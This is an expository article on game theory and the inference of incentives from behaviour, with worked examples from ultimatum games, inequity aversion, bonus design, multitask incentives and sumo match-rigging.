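# Inferring incentives from behaviour: how economists model incentives in games and what observed play can reveal

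## What an incentive is and why it cannot be seen directly

An incentive is what a person, firm or other decision maker stands to gain from taking one action rather than another. Economists study incentives largely with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others are likely to do. In a textbook problem, they specify who the players are, what each can do and what each wants, then work out what will happen. Much applied work goes in the opposite direction, from behaviour to motives. For example, a competition authority may have a record of two airlines' fares and want to know what the airlines were after. Machine-learning researchers face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, where they infer from an agent's behaviour the reward that the agent acts to increase. In both cases, the analyst has to infer the incentive using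 a model, because nobody can observe it directly.

In symbols, the incentive to choose action *a* over action *b* is

E[u(a)] − E[u(b)]

The letter *u* stands for the player's payoff, a number that measures how much the player values an outcome, counting all motives. Money is often part of the payoff but seldom all of it. *Philosophy of Game Theory*, a survey of the field's foundations, mentions winning and feeling guilty alongside material prizes. The *E* stands for expected value, which is needed because an action's result usually depends on things the player does not know. An action's expected payoff is the sum of the payoffs of all its possible results, each multiplied by the probability the player gives it. Those probabilities are the player's beliefs, and they may be wrong. A player who maximises expected payoff picks *a* if the difference is positive and *b* if it is negative.

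An incentive can depend as much on beliefs as on payoffs. Rasmusen (2005), in *The Rules of the Game*, imagines an entrepreneur who might open a dry cleaner's in a town that already has one. There is a 30% chance of recession. If the established firm keeps its prices high, the newcomer makes 100 thousand dollars in normal times and 40 thousand in a recession, so 82 thousand in expectation. If the established firm starts a price war, the newcomer can expect to lose 118 thousand. Staying out yields nothing. A newcomer who thinks there is a 50% chance of a price war has an incentive to enter of −18 thousand and stays out. But the established firm can also expect to lose 68 thousand if it fights, and to make 82 thousand if it doesn't. A newcomer who works this out stops expecting a price war, and the incentive to enter becomes +82 thousand, even though tastes and the market are unchanged.

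### One price cut, three explanations

Suppose a shop cuts its price. At the old price it earns 1,000 euros a week, or 500 if its rival undercuts it. At the lower price it earns 900 if the rival keeps its price and 700 if the rival cuts too. An owner who cares only about profit, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that the rival will cut, expects 950 from keeping the old price and 880 from lowering it. The shop cut its price even though such an owner's incentive to do so would be −70 euros a week.

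Perhaps the owner wants market share and values the extra customers at 150 euros a week beyond the profit they bring, which raises the incentive to +80. Or perhaps the owner wants only profit but thinks there is a six in ten chance that a rival will cut its price. Keeping the price is then worth 700 and cutting it is worth 780, so the incentive is again +80. Or perhaps the owner has misread demand and expects the cut to bring in 150 euros a week more than it will. The incentive is still +80 because the formula uses the owner's beliefs, although the accounts will later show that the cut lost money.

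A passer-by who sees a new price tag cannot tell which of these owners set the price. The owner's incentive is latent, meaning it is present but unobserved. Asking the owner may help, but the answer is also a form of behaviour, and the owner may have reasons not to be fully truthful.

The same thing happens in laboratories, where the experimenter controls nearly everything. In the ultimatum game one person, the proposer, offers another a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split it as proposed, and if the responder refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as a sign that people like fairness. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, showed how weak that inference is. He considered proposers with two kinds of payoff and three kinds of belief about how the chance of acceptance grows with the offer, and computed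 what each would do. With 12 dollars to divide, his formulas give these offers:

| Proposer's belief about acceptance | Values only own money | Values both players' money equally |
|---|---|---|
| Even chance at $0, rising to certain at $6 | $3 | $6 |
| No chance at $0, rising to certain at $6 | $6 | $6 |
| No chance at $0, rising to certain at $12 | $6 | $8 |

Four of the six types offer an even split. Two of those four care only about themselves and offer half because they expect a smaller offer to be rejected too often. If these were the only six types, either of the other two offers would be informative, since three dollars would point to a selfish proposer and eight to a fair-minded one. In practice, proposers often offer an even split, which doesn't reveal whether they are selfish or fair-minded.

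### A game in which beliefs drop out

There are games where the observer can ignore beliefs, and the best known is the prisoner's dilemma. In the story as told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. A robber who confesses while the other stays silent goes free, and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both get early parole; if both stay silent, the prosecutor can only convict them on minor firearms charges. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other robber, and confessing as defecting. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, gives the game the payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 1, with the row player's number first in each cell:

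| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a given choice by the others. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so defecting is the best response in both cases. If Row is unsure and gives probability *q* to Column's cooperating, the expected payoff is 4q + 2(1 − q) from defecting and 3q + 1(1 − q) from cooperating. The difference is 1 whatever *q* is, so the incentive to defect does not depend on Row's belief.

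A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one player cooperates, that player could raise their payoff from 1 to 2 by defecting. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to cooperation would fall from 2 to 1. It is the game's only Nash equilibrium, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 3.

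The dry cleaners are closer to the usual case, in which a player's best response depends on what they believe the other will do. To infer payoffs in that case, an observer has to assume something about those beliefs, and one way is to assume that the players are in a Nash equilibrium. Each player is then responding to what the others actually do, so the observer can use the rivals' recorded behaviour in place of the unseen beliefs. If the assumption is wrong, a shopkeeper who misjudged the rival would seem to have unusual tastes.

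### Payoffs have no natural zero and no natural unit

Doubling every payoff in the table and adding 10 turns 4, 3, 2 and 1 into 18, 16, 14 and 12. The incentive to defect rises from 1 to 2, but nobody behaves differently. The added constant cancels when one expected payoff is subtracted from another, and multiplying by a positive number changes the size of the difference but not its sign. Similarly, Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, but the warmer of two days is the same on both scales. The lecture notes *Static Discrete Choice Models* make the same point for choices with a random element, where neither operation changes the probability that someone picks a given option, provided the multiplication also applies to the random part.

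An incentive of 80 has no meaning until economists fix a scale. They do this by convention, for instance by giving "stay out of the market" the value zero and measuring the other options in thousands of dollars. They can then compare one player's incentives with each other, but a payoff of 4 for both Row and Column does not mean that the two are equally pleased. Analysing the prisoner's dilemma does not require comparing payoffs between players. In its simplest form, it requires only each player's ranking of the four outcomes. The sizes of the payoffs matter when a player has to choose between uncertain prospects.

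Payoffs can also change in another way that leaves behaviour the same, and this limits inference more. If we subtract 2 from Row's payoffs when Column cooperates and leave the others unchanged, Row gets 1 from cooperating and 2 from defecting, whatever Column does. Row still gains 1 by defecting, so Row's behaviour is the same as before, but Row now prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. If Column's payoffs change in the same way, both players have this preference and there is no longer a dilemma. No record of their choices could distinguish this pair from the original one, because each player chooses only their own action and so never chooses between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Lehtinen makes a version of this argument against the economist Ken Binmore, who treats payoffs as revealed preferences, or records of choice. Lehtinen argues that players' choices in a game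 cannot define its payoffs because players never choose from among all its outcomes.

### Stated incentive, actual incentive, behaviour, outcome

When people talk about incentives, they often confuse the stated incentive, the actual incentive, the behaviour and the outcome. The stated incentive is the purpose or reward rule that somebody has announced. In the shop's case, it might be a window poster about giving something back to loyal customers. The actual incentive is the one the owner acts on, perhaps a wish to take customers from the rival. The behaviour is the price cut. The outcome might be that the rival matches the cut within a week, and both shops end up with their old customers and thinner margins.

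Any of these can differ from the next. Experiments show this for stated and actual incentives, since the experimenter announces exactly how much money each result will pay. Weibull (2000), in *Testing game theory*, points out that experimenters specify the rules and the money carefully but only assume what their subjects want. The early studies assumed that subjects wanted money for themselves. Yet many responders in ultimatum games turn down small offers of real money and get nothing, because something else outweighs the money for them.

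Behaviour also reveals only part of a player's plan. Rasmusen defines a strategy as a full set of instructions for every situation that might arise, including those the player never expects to reach. He notes that this makes strategies, unlike actions, unobservable. In his example, France did not fight when Germany remilitarised the Rhineland in 1936. If France had adopted the strategy of fighting if and only if Germany moved in, Germany would have stayed out, and France would still not have fought. France's action is the same in both cases, but the strategies differ in what France would do if Germany moved in, which never happens under the second strategy.

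Outcomes are even further from incentives, because all the players produce them jointly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* notes in its opening definition that the outcome may be one that no player intended. Both robbers in the dilemma end up with a payoff of 2, but it would be a mistake to conclude that either was aiming for it.

### When more data would not help

Economists call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the kind at hand, together with the model's assumptions, would leave only one possible value for it. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of the word's many senses, Lewbel (2018) stresses that the question of identification comes before any statistics. If two different values imply exactly the same data, no method of estimation can be relied on to find the right one, however large the sample.

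Having too little data is a different problem, and collecting more solves it. Watching ten million shops instead of ten gives a much more precise estimate of how often shops cut their prices. But it doesn't help establish whether a given owner wanted market share or misread demand, because both explanations predict the same cut. One of the oldest examples of this in economics concerns pig iron. Lewbel credits Philip Wright with noticing, in 1915, that an apparent demand curve for pig iron, which oddly sloped upwards, was really a supply curve. Demand had been shifting from year to year, so the recorded prices and quantities traced out the behaviour of the producers. Another decade of similar records would have made the estimate of the supply curve more precise, but would not have revealed the demand curve.

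When more data of the same kind cannot help, a different kind can. An economist could return to the shop after a few months, when the owner has seen the takings. An owner who had misread demand will probably put the price back up, and one who wanted market share will leave it. An economist could also ask owners beforehand how likely they thought a rival was to cut its price. Manski argues for measuring expectations as probabilities in this way instead of assuming them. Even then, the inference rests on a model. The return visit is informative only if the owner's aims have not changed, and the survey only if owners report what they believe.

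### From play back to payoffs

Economists therefore infer incentives from behaviour in a standard way. They start with a record of what the players did and the rules, which they call the game form (the players, their moves and what each knows). They then add assumptions about what the players believed and how rationally they acted on those beliefs. The result is a set of possible payoffs that would make the observed behaviour sensible. Under strong assumptions, the set may contain only one value.

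Inferences about incentives depend heavily on the added assumptions, and the data seldom test those assumptions one at a time. Weibull breaks the old prediction for the ultimatum game, that proposers offer little and responders accept it, into five hypotheses about what each player wants, how rational each is and what the proposer knows about the responder. When subjects don't behave as predicted, the experiment shows that at least one of the five is false, but researchers need other evidence to tell which.

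The dry cleaner example illustrates the procedure. Suppose an observer knows the profit figures and sees the newcomer enter. The newcomer may also care about something other than profit, such as living in that town or beating an old rival. Let *m* be the value of this extra motive, in thousands of dollars, and let *q* be the probability the newcomer assigned to prices staying high. Entering was worthwhile if 82q − 118(1 − q) + m is at least zero, or equivalently if *m* is at least 118 − 200q. An observer who assumes the newcomer was certain prices would stay high sets *q* to 1 and learns only that *m* is at least −82, so the newcomer might even have disliked the business. An observer who assumes the newcomer saw an even chance of a price war concludes from the same entry that *m* is at least 18, so the newcomer must have wanted something besides profit.

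## How economists write incentives into a game

Inferring payoffs from play reverses the usual way of constructing a game, which Weibull describes in steps. An analyst starts with the game form, which determines the possible plays. A play is one complete route through the game, from the first move to the last. The analyst then assigns a material consequence to every play, usually a sum of money for each player, and Weibull calls the result a game protocol. A protocol becomes a game only once each player also has a payoff for every play.

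The payoffs in a game depend on the players' own preferences. An experimenter can make a refusal cost someone ten dollars, but cannot control how much that person minds the loss. Similarly, employers who write bonus schemes set the size of the bonus but not how much workers value it.

Economists can create different protocols from the same set of moves by changing the payoffs. In the experiments in *A Choice Prediction Competition for Social Preferences in Simple Extensive Form Games*, the first player either ends the game or lets the second choose between two divisions of money. Suppose that ending the game gives each player 50 dollars. If the second player can choose between a 90/10 division in the first player's favour and nothing for either, the result is a small ultimatum game. If the choice is between 80 dollars each and 160 for the second player alone, the game tests whether the first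 player trusts the second.

Weibull attaches payoffs to plays rather than directly to money, because people may care how they came by the money. Someone who would accept ten dollars from a friend may refuse ten dollars that were stolen.

### Thirty-six games from one set of rules

Weibull's main example is the small ultimatum game. A proposer with 100 dollars can offer an equal split, which ends the game, or offer to keep 90 and give the responder 10, which the responder can accept or reject.

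| Play | Proposer's money | Responder's money |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 |
| 90/10, accepted | 90 | 10 |
| 90/10, rejected | 0 | 0 |

A player who is never indifferent can rank three plays in 3! = 6 ways. There are therefore 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings for two such players, and each pair turns the same protocol into a different game. Weibull calls these ordinal games because they specify only the order of each player's preferences.

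To predict how the players will play, an analyst needs a rule for picking out outcomes, called a solution concept. Nash equilibrium is too permissive here. Suppose both players care only about their own money. It is an equilibrium for the proposer to offer 90/10 and the responder to accept. But it is also an equilibrium for the proposer to offer an equal split and the responder to plan to reject 90/10. The proposer would lose 50 dollars by switching to 90/10, and the responder loses nothing by planning to reject it, because it is never offered. If it were offered, though, a responder who wanted money would take the 10 dollars.

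Subgame perfection, which Reinhard Selten introduced in 1965, excludes plans of this kind. A subgame is everything that can follow from some point in a game, provided the players know when play has reached it. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including the whole game. In the small ultimatum game, the only subgame apart from the whole is the responder's choice. The analyst can therefore work backwards, first finding what the responder would do and then what the proposer should do given that response.

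Doing this for all 36 games shows how little the rules determine. The responder would accept the 90/10 offer in half of their six possible rankings. In either case, the proposer prefers the equal split to the result of making that offer in half of their own rankings. The subgame-perfect outcome is therefore the equal split in 18 games, an accepted 90/10 offer in nine, and a rejected one in the other nine. In those last nine, the proposer would rather both players get nothing than share equally, which is an unusual preference but one the rules allow.

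In this game the old prediction is an accepted 90/10 offer, and Weibull's five hypotheses behind it are:

- H1: The responder prefers accepting the 90/10 offer to rejecting it.
- H2: The responder acts on that preference.
- H3: The proposer knows that H1 and H2 hold, or thinks it likely enough.
- H4: The proposer prefers an accepted 90/10 offer to the equal split.
- H5: The proposer acts on this knowledge and this preference.

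For a proposer who cares only about money, "likely enough" means a probability above 5/9, or about 56%. Offering 90/10 brings 90 dollars with probability *p*, which beats a certain 50 dollars only if 90*p* is greater than 50.

An equal split contradicts the prediction, but subgame perfection may still hold. Suppose the responder likes the equal split best and would rather reject 90/10 than accept it, as Weibull says many subjects do. A greedy proposer who knows this is choosing between 50 dollars and nothing, so he offers the equal split. H1 is false, but the players have done what subgame perfection predicts. The same is true if H4 is false because the proposer likes the equal split best. If only H3 is false, the proposer wrongly expects a rejection, so play departs from the subgame-perfect outcome even though both players are acting sensibly on what they want and believe.

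H2 and H5 seem safe to assume in a game this small, but they fail in chess, since no human can find the best move from every position, however much they want to win. Bargaining experiments with several rounds fall between these two cases. Weibull cites work by Eric Johnson and colleagues, who used software to show that many subjects did not consider the later stages before making their first decision. According to *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*, most researchers now accept that limited reasoning and a concern for fairness both contribute to the results, but have found it hard to say how much each matters.

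Experimenters can learn something about players' incentives by changing the form of the game so that only one player has a choice. EconPort, a teaching site, describes a game in which the first player can share 20 dollars equally or take 16, and the second can respond to taking by destroying all the money. In the full game, instructors can expect sizeable groups of both sharers and takers. When the second player cannot respond, between 75% and 90% of first players take. H4 therefore holds for most people, and many who share in the full game probably do so because they fear punishment. When only the second player has a choice, between 5% and 20% destroy the money.

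That last figure may understate how many would do so in the full game. According to Weibull, Armin Falk and colleagues found that responders' willingness to reject an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered. A 90/10 offer from someone who could have split equally is more insulting than the same offer from someone whose only alternative was to keep everything. Changing the money on a branch that nobody takes can therefore change the payoffs on the branch players do take. So before analysts study the last part of a game in isolation, as they often do, they must write down the payoffs for the whole protocol.

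A player's payoffs may even depend on the other player's payoffs. Weibull imagines a coin toss that decides which of two people will divide 100 dollars, either 50/50 or 90/10. Each wants to be generous if the other would be, and greedy otherwise. The same protocol is then consistent with two games, one in which both would share equally and one in which both would keep 90 dollars. There may also be no consistent game, for example if a younger sibling wants whatever the elder wants and the elder always wants something different from the younger. Weibull expects such cases to be rare in ordinary economic settings, but regards experiments on dividing money as close to the worst case.

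His remedy is to ask people what they want. Experimenters would have subjects rank all the plays, including those that depend on other people's moves, then publish the rankings and let subjects revise them until nobody wants to change. Lehtinen notes that game theorists usually just assume the payoffs instead.

### A formula for disliking inequality

One way to postulate payoffs without allowing all 36 games is to propose a formula. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, start with a player's own money and subtract something for inequality. With two players, one receiving *x* and the other *y*, the payoff of the one who receives *x* is

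U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

The weight α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Only one of the two terms can apply at a time. Both weights are zero for a purely selfish player. Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so β is no larger than α. They also assume that β is at least zero and below 1. If β were 1, a player would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead by a dollar.

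In the small ultimatum game, the formula gives these payoffs, with the proposer's β and the responder's α:

| Play | Proposer's payoff | Responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50 | 50 |
| 90/10, accepted | 90 − 80β | 10 − 80α |
| 90/10, rejected | 0 | 0 |

The responder rejects if 10 − 80α is below zero, which means α is above 1/8. An α of 1/8 is a mild dislike, since a person with that value would give up only an eighth of a dollar to close a one-dollar gap. In a full ultimatum game, where the proposer can offer any share, the responder rejects shares below α/(1 + 2α). This threshold is 20% of the money when α is 1/3 and 30% when α is 3/4, and it stays below half however large α becomes.

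The proposer prefers the equal split if 90 − 80β is below 50, which means β is above 1/2. Ignoring ties, the formula allows two rankings for each player, so only four of the 36 games are possible under it. In three of those four, the subgame-perfect outcome is the equal split. The exception is a proposer with β below 1/2 facing a responder with α below 1/8. An observer who sees an equal split, and trusts both the formula and subgame perfection, can rule out that combination but cannot tell which of the other three produced it.

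The formula fits the broad pattern of the experiments. Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 offers from several countries and found that 71% were between 40% and 50% of the money and fewer than 4% were below 20%. Almost nobody offered more than half. If people differ in α, the formula also explains why responders reject small offers more often than large ones.

If dislike of inequality grows in strict proportion to the gap, the rejection threshold is a fixed share of the money, so a responder who rejects a tenth of 20 rupees should also reject a tenth of 20,000. Fehr and Schmidt cite an Indonesian experiment in which the stakes were worth three months' income and proposers still made mostly generous offers. But *An Introduction to Other-Regarding Preferences With An Application to Contract Design* (Eira, 2018) describes a later experiment in a poor Indian village where the stakes rose a thousandfold,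 to as much as 20,000 rupees. The experimenters worded the instructions to elicit low offers, and at the highest stakes responders rejected almost none of them, which a strictly proportional dislike of inequality cannot explain.

The formula also leaves out how the players reached an outcome, so it cannot account for the finding by Falk and colleagues. Fehr and Schmidt accept that intentions matter, but left them out because the theory that includes them is much harder to apply, particularly with more than two players.

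### Choosing a bonus

Economists also use games to design incentives. They take the payoffs as given and look for material consequences that will lead the players to do what the designer wants.

Suppose an employer wants a worker to put effort into a project but can see only whether the project succeeds. Effort raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, but the worker dislikes it as much as losing 10 in pay. The employer pays a bonus *b* only if the project succeeds. The worker is risk-neutral, meaning they value a gamble at its average payoff. Their expected payoff is 0.8*b* − 10 if they make the effort and 0.4*b* if they don't.

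The bonus has to meet two conditions. The incentive constraint requires effort to be at least as good for the worker as slacking:

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0.4b, so b ≥ 25

The participation constraint requires taking the job and making the effort to be at least as good as the worker's best alternative. If that alternative is worth nothing, the constraint is

0.8b − 10 ≥ 0, so b ≥ 12.5

With a bonus of 20, the worker would accept the job but slack, because slacking would be worth 8 and working only 6. At a bonus of 25 the two are worth the same, and economists conventionally assume that an indifferent worker does what the employer wants.

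With a bonus of 25, the worker who makes the effort expects 20 in pay and bears a cost of 10, so the job is worth 10 more than the alternative. The employer cannot recover this gain by lowering the bonus, because the worker would then stop making the effort. If the worker's alternative were instead a job worth 14, the employer could add a fixed wage of 4. The fixed wage helps satisfy the participation constraint but does not change the incentive constraint, because the worker receives it with or without the effort.

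The employer may decide not to pay for effort. If success is worth *V* to the employer and the alternative job is again worth nothing, expected profit is 0.8V − 20 with the bonus of 25 and 0.4V without it, so the bonus is worthwhile only if *V* is at least 50. Yet effort adds 0.4V in value and costs the worker 10, so it creates more than it costs whenever *V* is above 25. When *V* is between 25 and 50, the employer pays no bonus and the worker makes no effort. An outsider might wrongly conclude that the employer did not care about the project.

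An outsider who can see the bonus and the effort, but not what the effort costs the worker, can still put limits on that cost. If the worker makes the effort when the bonus is 30, the incentive constraint is 0.8 × 30 − *c* ≥ 0.4 × 30, where *c* is the cost, so *c* is at most 12 but could be as low as zero. If the same worker slacks when the bonus is 20, *c* must also be at least 8, so the two observations together place it between 8 and 12.

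As with the dry cleaner, even that range depends on assumptions about beliefs and other motives. For instance, if the worker thinks effort raises the chance of success only to 0.6 and makes the effort for a bonus of 30, the cost of effort is at most 6.

Designers can be wrong about payoffs too, since changing the money may change how people feel about the act. CORE Econ's *Using experiments to study economic behaviour* describes Israeli day-care centres where late pick-ups doubled after the centres began fining parents who came late. The parents may have felt obliged to come on time until the fine made lateness something they could pay for. The bonus example also assumes a single task, and rewarding only some of a worker's tasks creates further problems.

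### Motives go in before the analysis begins

Game theorists have a rule that everything affecting a player's choice, apart from beliefs, belongs in the payoffs. Lehtinen explains it through Ken Binmore's distinction between modelling a game and analysing it. Modelling means writing down the players' options, information and payoffs, and analysing means applying a solution concept to that model. Once the analysis has begun, nobody may add a new motive to explain a surprising result. Anyone who thinks the players had another motive should go back and model a different game.

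To apply the rule to the prisoner's dilemma, suppose that its 4, 3, 2 and 1 are sums of money and that both players dislike inequality, with α and β equal to 1/2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and is ahead by 3, so their payoff is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The cooperator gets 1 and is behind by 3, so their payoff is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | −0.5, 2.5 |
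| **Row defects** | 2.5, −0.5 | 2, 2 |

Now a player who expects the other to cooperate does best by cooperating too, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, as is mutual defection. Such players are not in a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperating does not make them irrational. Weibull likewise argues that it is an empirical question whether experimental subjects facing these sums of money are in a prisoner's dilemma.

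The rule works less well when preferences change during play. *Philosophy of Game Theory* gives the example of a dieter who can walk home past a bakery or take a detour, while the baker decides whether to pay for a machine that fills the street with the smell of fresh bread. When leaving the office, the dieter prefers not to buy a bun. If the analyst fixes that preference for the whole game, the baker has no reason to pay for the smell, although such tricks often work. Payoffs can depend on whether the street smells of bread, but the usual definition of a game assumes that the dieter ranks the plays the same way at the bakery door as at the office.

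A deeper objection is that a theory which puts every motive into the payoffs can explain anything. Lehtinen quotes Binmore's remark that, where players can see all earlier moves, any behaviour fits backward induction "if we are allowed to fill in the payoffs after the event". The small ultimatum game supports this, since each of its three plays is the subgame-perfect outcome of at least nine of the 36 games. Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, distinguishes two claims that defenders of the theory tend to conflate. Experiments have refuted the claim that people maximise visible rewards. No experiment could refute the claim that they maximise utility, because nobody observes utility, and this claim would fit the behaviour of non-human organisms equally well. *From old issues to new directions in experimental psychology and economics* (2001) makes a similar complaint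 about experimenters who blame a failed prediction on rewards being too small, since one can always imagine a larger reward.

The philosopher of economics Guala argues that game theory is more than a tautology and that refining the players' preferences cannot explain all the anomalies experimenters have found. For a single play of a single game, though, the theory does seem to be a tautology, and it needs some outside restriction on the payoffs before its predictions could turn out false. The usual restriction is to hold payoffs fixed across games. An analyst who uses one game to learn how much people dislike inequality must then assume the same degree of dislike when predicting what they will do in another.

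Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, defend their formula with a market experiment that Alvin Roth and colleagues ran in four countries. Nine proposers each offered a share of a sum to one responder, who could accept or reject only the highest offer. Within about six rounds, the responder was getting almost the whole sum. In ultimatum games in the same countries, players divided the money fairly evenly.

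The formula predicts both results with the same weights. In the ultimatum game, a responder who dislikes being behind can restore equality by rejecting the offer. In the market game, a losing proposer cannot prevent inequality, because another proposer will make a deal with the responder. So even a proposer who strongly dislikes inequality gains by bidding slightly more than the others, and the bidding stops only when at least two proposers offer the whole sum.

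This is an advantage over an explanation that invokes a different social norm for each experiment. But purely selfish players would also bid away the whole sum, so the market result alone gives no reason to prefer the formula to self-interest. The formula is supported by its ability to account for both games. Fehr and Schmidt also admit that many combinations of weights would fit the ultimatum data and that their comparison across games was only a rough first test. Binmore and Shaked argue in *Experimental Economics* that the data do not support Fehr and Schmidt's claims for the theory.

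Binmore's main worry is that fitted payoffs may not carry over to new situations. About half of inexperienced subjects cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, but behaviour changes markedly as they gain experience. An analyst who fitted a taste for equality to the beginners would predict experienced players' behaviour badly. Binmore thinks many beginners are following a habit suited to repeated dealings with the same people. Fehr and Schmidt answer that, without a theory of which norm applies in which situation, the habit explanation could fit any result.

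In their original paper, Fehr and Schmidt proposed a variant of the market game that could give clearer evidence. The responder may choose any offer, not just the highest, and the chosen proposer may then withdraw and leave everyone with nothing. Selfish proposers would never withdraw from a deal that paid them something, so the competition would go on as before. Proposers who dislike inequality might withdraw from a lopsided deal, and a responder who foresaw this might choose an equal split over a higher offer.

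## Why stated incentives differ from the ones people act on

The worker in the bonus example had one task and one reward, so the reward only had to be large enough. Most announced incentives are more complicated. Some leave out part of what the employer wants, some compete with unannounced payoffs, and some change how people see the act they apply to. A rule can also shape behaviour even when nobody is pursuing the reward.

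### Rewards that cover part of the job

Universities hope for good teaching but promote lecturers mostly for their research. Kerr (1995) uses this example in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of his 1975 paper. He explains that people find out which activities bring rewards and then do them, or at least pretend to, often neglecting everything else.

Kerr's idea of a reward system included more than pay, since lecturers gain largely promotion and reputation from research. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) criticises later research on accounting and control for reducing that idea to incentive pay. An analyst who considers only incentive pay may study a bonus scheme closely and miss the reward that matters most to the staff.

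*Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this problem. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of only some of them. The tasks are perfect substitutes for the worker, meaning an hour on one is as tiring as an hour on another. People don't mind a certain amount of work, so a worker on a flat wage still does that much and is willing to divide it as the employer asks.

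Suppose a school wants a teacher to teach both basic skills and curiosity, but tests measure only basic skills. The teacher is happy to work 40 hours a week. Working *h* hours beyond that is as unpleasant as losing h²/2 euros, so each extra hour is worse than the last. The school values the work at 100√b + 100√c euros, where *b* and *c* are the hours spent on basic skills and on curiosity.

On a flat wage, the teacher spends 20 hours on basics and 20 on curiosity. The school then adds a bonus for test results that comes to 7 euros for every hour spent on basics. Moving an hour from curiosity to basics now earns the teacher 7 euros without any extra work, so the teacher moves all 20 hours. The teacher also works longer, stopping at 47 hours, when 7 euros no longer makes up for another hour of work.

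| Bonus per hour on basics | Hours on basics | Hours on curiosity | Value to school | Cost to teacher | Value minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 894 | 0 | 894 |
| 1 | 41 | 0 | 640 | 0.5 | 640 |
| 7 | 47 | 0 | 686 | 24.5 | 661 |
| 15 | 55 | 0 | 742 | 112.5 | 629 |

The table leaves out the wage and the bonus because they only move money from the school to the teacher. Every bonus scheme yields at most about 661, so the flat wage is best, even though the teacher responds strongly to money and the tests measure basics perfectly. With these numbers, a bonus would be better only if curiosity were worth less than about 30% as much as basics.

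Even a one-euro bonus drives the time spent on curiosity to zero, because the teacher had no preference between the tasks to begin with. A teacher who would give up 3 euros an hour to teach curiosity would ignore it. The result is also less extreme when the tasks are only partly substitutes. If the tests are accurate, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus then reduces to

bonus = B₁ − d × B₂

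B₁ is the value of an extra hour on basics, B₂ is the value of an extra hour on curiosity, and *d* is the number of hours of curiosity that an extra hour on basics displaces. If B₁ is 30, B₂ is 40 and *d* is 0.5, the best bonus is 10 euros, compared with 30 if the school valued only basics. If B₂ is 80 instead, the best bonus is −10 euros, so the school should penalise good test results. If teaching basics makes it easier to teach curiosity, *d* is negative and the best bonus is above 30 euros.

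Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why firms offer so few explicit incentives. At the time, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. A sales bonus would tempt a salaried manager to neglect the restaurant's long-term value because the manager, unlike a franchisee, does not bear the resulting loss. The pattern fits the model, but the comparison was not an experiment, and franchisees may differ from managers in other ways.

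People can also raise a performance measure without improving what it is supposed to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a state test of basic skills to improve her own rating. Designers of AI systems have a similar difficulty with training rewards. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares these rewards to contracts that cannot cover every eventuality.

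### Payoffs nobody announced

In professional sumo, the stated incentive is to win. Wrestlers in the top divisions fight 15 bouts in each tournament, and their results determine their rank, which determines their salary. In their 2002 study *Winning Isn't Everything*, Duggan and Levitt looked for evidence that some wrestlers were losing on purpose.

Most wins in a sumo tournament are worth about three places in the rankings. The eighth is worth about 11 places, because a wrestler with eight wins is sure to rise and one with seven falls. Duggan and Levitt estimate that one place is worth roughly 3,000 dollars a year. A wrestler who goes into his last bout with seven wins and seven losses therefore has about 33,000 dollars a year at stake, while an opponent who already has eight wins has about 9,000.

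*Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, by Hori and Iwamoto, models wrestlers as comparing a rigged bout with an honest one. If each has an even chance in an honest bout, the wrestler on 7–7 gains half of 33,000 dollars from a guaranteed win, and his opponent gives up half of 9,000 by agreeing to lose. Both are better off if the wrestler on 7–7 pays his opponent between 4,500 and 16,500 dollars.

The risk of exposure narrows that range. If each wrestler sees a 2% chance of a scandal that would cost him 200,000 dollars, he counts this as a loss of 4,000. The buyer will then pay at most 12,500, and the seller will accept at least 8,500. At a 5% chance, the buyer will pay at most 6,500 and the seller wants at least 14,500, so they make no deal.

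Duggan and Levitt had records of about 32,000 bouts between January 1989 and January 2000. In these tournaments, 12.2% of wrestlers finished with seven wins and 26.0% with eight, whereas each figure would be 19.6% if every bout were a coin toss. On the final day, wrestlers with a 7–7 record won about 25 percentage points more often than expected, or about 75% of the time against an equal opponent. If rigging explains the whole excess, about half of these bouts were rigged, since a wrestler who wins every rigged bout and half of the others wins 75% overall.

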